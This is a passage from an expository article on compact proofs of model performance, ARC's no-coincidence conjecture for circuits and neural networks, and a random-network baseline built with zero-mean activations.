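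Earlier work tried to shorten such proofs by first understanding the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to pick the largest number in a short list, and wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving a lower bound on their accuracy. A proof that runs the model on every possible list gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest to check, while a lower bound of 0 needs no computation but gives no information. The strategies in between used facts about how the models work. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds.

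The main obstacle was leftover noise in the weights that had no structure to describe. A proof has to allow for every small error pointing the same way. If 256 leftover terms can each contribute up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total of 2.56. Someone who assumes the terms are independent would expect them to mostly cancel and leave about 0.16 at most. In a deep network, these allowances build up from layer to layer until the guarantee is too weak to use. A heuristic estimate may stay accurate, but it could also be wrong.

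### Coincidences that need a reason

The no-coincidence conjecture concerns explanations that are weaker than proofs but still checkable. Informally, the conjecture is that if a network or circuit has a property that would be extremely improbable by chance, there is a structural reason for it. Winer gives the example of a circuit of random reversible gates that returns every input unchanged. There are (2ᴺ)! ways to rearrange the possible strings of N bits, so for N = 4 the chance that a random rearrangement leaves every string in place is about one in 20 trillion. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first half.

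ARC's Eric Neyman published a formal version in 2025, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits C on 3n bits and one property, which C has if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that kind, and a random output ends in n zeros with a chance of 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect 2ⁿ cases. The chance of none at all is about e to the power of −2ⁿ, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. The conjecture is that a fast checking program V exists that takes a circuit C and an explanation π such that

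1. for every circuit with the property, V accepts some π whose length is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size, and
2. for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

Either condition alone would be trivial to satisfy, since V could meet one by accepting everything and the other by rejecting everything. A circuit that flips the last bit of its input and leaves the other bits unchanged has the property, and that description would serve as π.

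V may accept some circuits that lack the property, so an explanation is weaker than a proof. If V could never be wrong, the conjecture would require short proofs for statements of the form "no input does this", and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. The conjecture does not cover the hash question, because the chance that no input gives all zeros is 0.37, and such an outcome needs no reason. But if none of the 2¹²⁸ outputs began with even ten zeros, when we would expect 2¹¹⁸ of them to, chance would not be a credible explanation.

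There is a good counting argument that chance never produces Neyman's property in circuits of moderate size. For n = 20, a circuit that behaved like a random function would have the property with probability about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. A circuit on 60 bits with 10,000 gates, each acting on three bits, has fewer than 10¹⁰ options for each gate, so there are fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits. The expected number that have the property by chance is therefore below 10⁻³⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so any that do have it must differ from random functions in some way.

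Winer notes that a strange property always allows a shorter description of the model. If only one in 2ᵏ possible settings of the weights has the property, we can list those settings and identify the model by its place in the list, which saves about k bits. But producing the list would mean testing every possible setting. The conjecture requires a reason that is both short and fast to check, which this counting argument doesn't supply. The case for such a reason rests mainly on experience in mathematics, where outrageous coincidences have usually turned out to have explanations.

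Stating the conjecture for neural networks requires knowing how a network with random weights would behave. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proved that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over a standard Gaussian. The rectifier averages 0.399, so it meets this condition only if 0.399 is subtracted from it.

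We can see why by tracking the correlation between the network's values for two inputs from layer to layer. For very wide random networks, the covariance formula for two rectified Gaussians gives the following correlations when the inputs start with a correlation of 0.6.

| Activation | Start | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Rectifier minus 0.399 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

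With the plain rectifier, each unit's positive average adds a component shared by the two inputs, so their outputs grow more alike. The shifted rectifier removes that average, and the outputs become less alike. A hundred outputs of the same sign are therefore not very surprising in a deep random ReLU network, but they would need an explanation in a deep network with the shifted rectifier. Dunbar and Aaronson propose networks with zero-mean activations as a candidate for the random class in the conjecture. Their theorem establishes the baseline but does not settle the conjecture.

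Even a proof of Neyman's version would be of little direct use to developers. Among random circuits with n = 10, V could accept up to 1%, while only about one in 10⁴⁴⁵ has the property. If V accepts exactly 1%, its acceptance raises the credence that a random circuit has the property by a factor of 100, to about one in 10⁴⁴³. A useful checker would have to be much stricter. The weak version is more interesting for what would follow if it were false. Some extremely improbable properties would then have no explanation that anyone could check efficiently, and ARC's hope of an explanation for every network, on which the matching sampling principle depends, would look much less plausible.

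The informal version is hard to test. ARC accepts that heuristic arguments often fail but holds that a more sophisticated argument can explain each failure, so any missing explanation can be treated as not yet found. Winer admits that ARC has no complete list of the types of structure and no good way of encoding them. Deliberately obfuscating the weights may also make any analysis of the finished network fail. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists, and a developer with a trained network would still have to find it.
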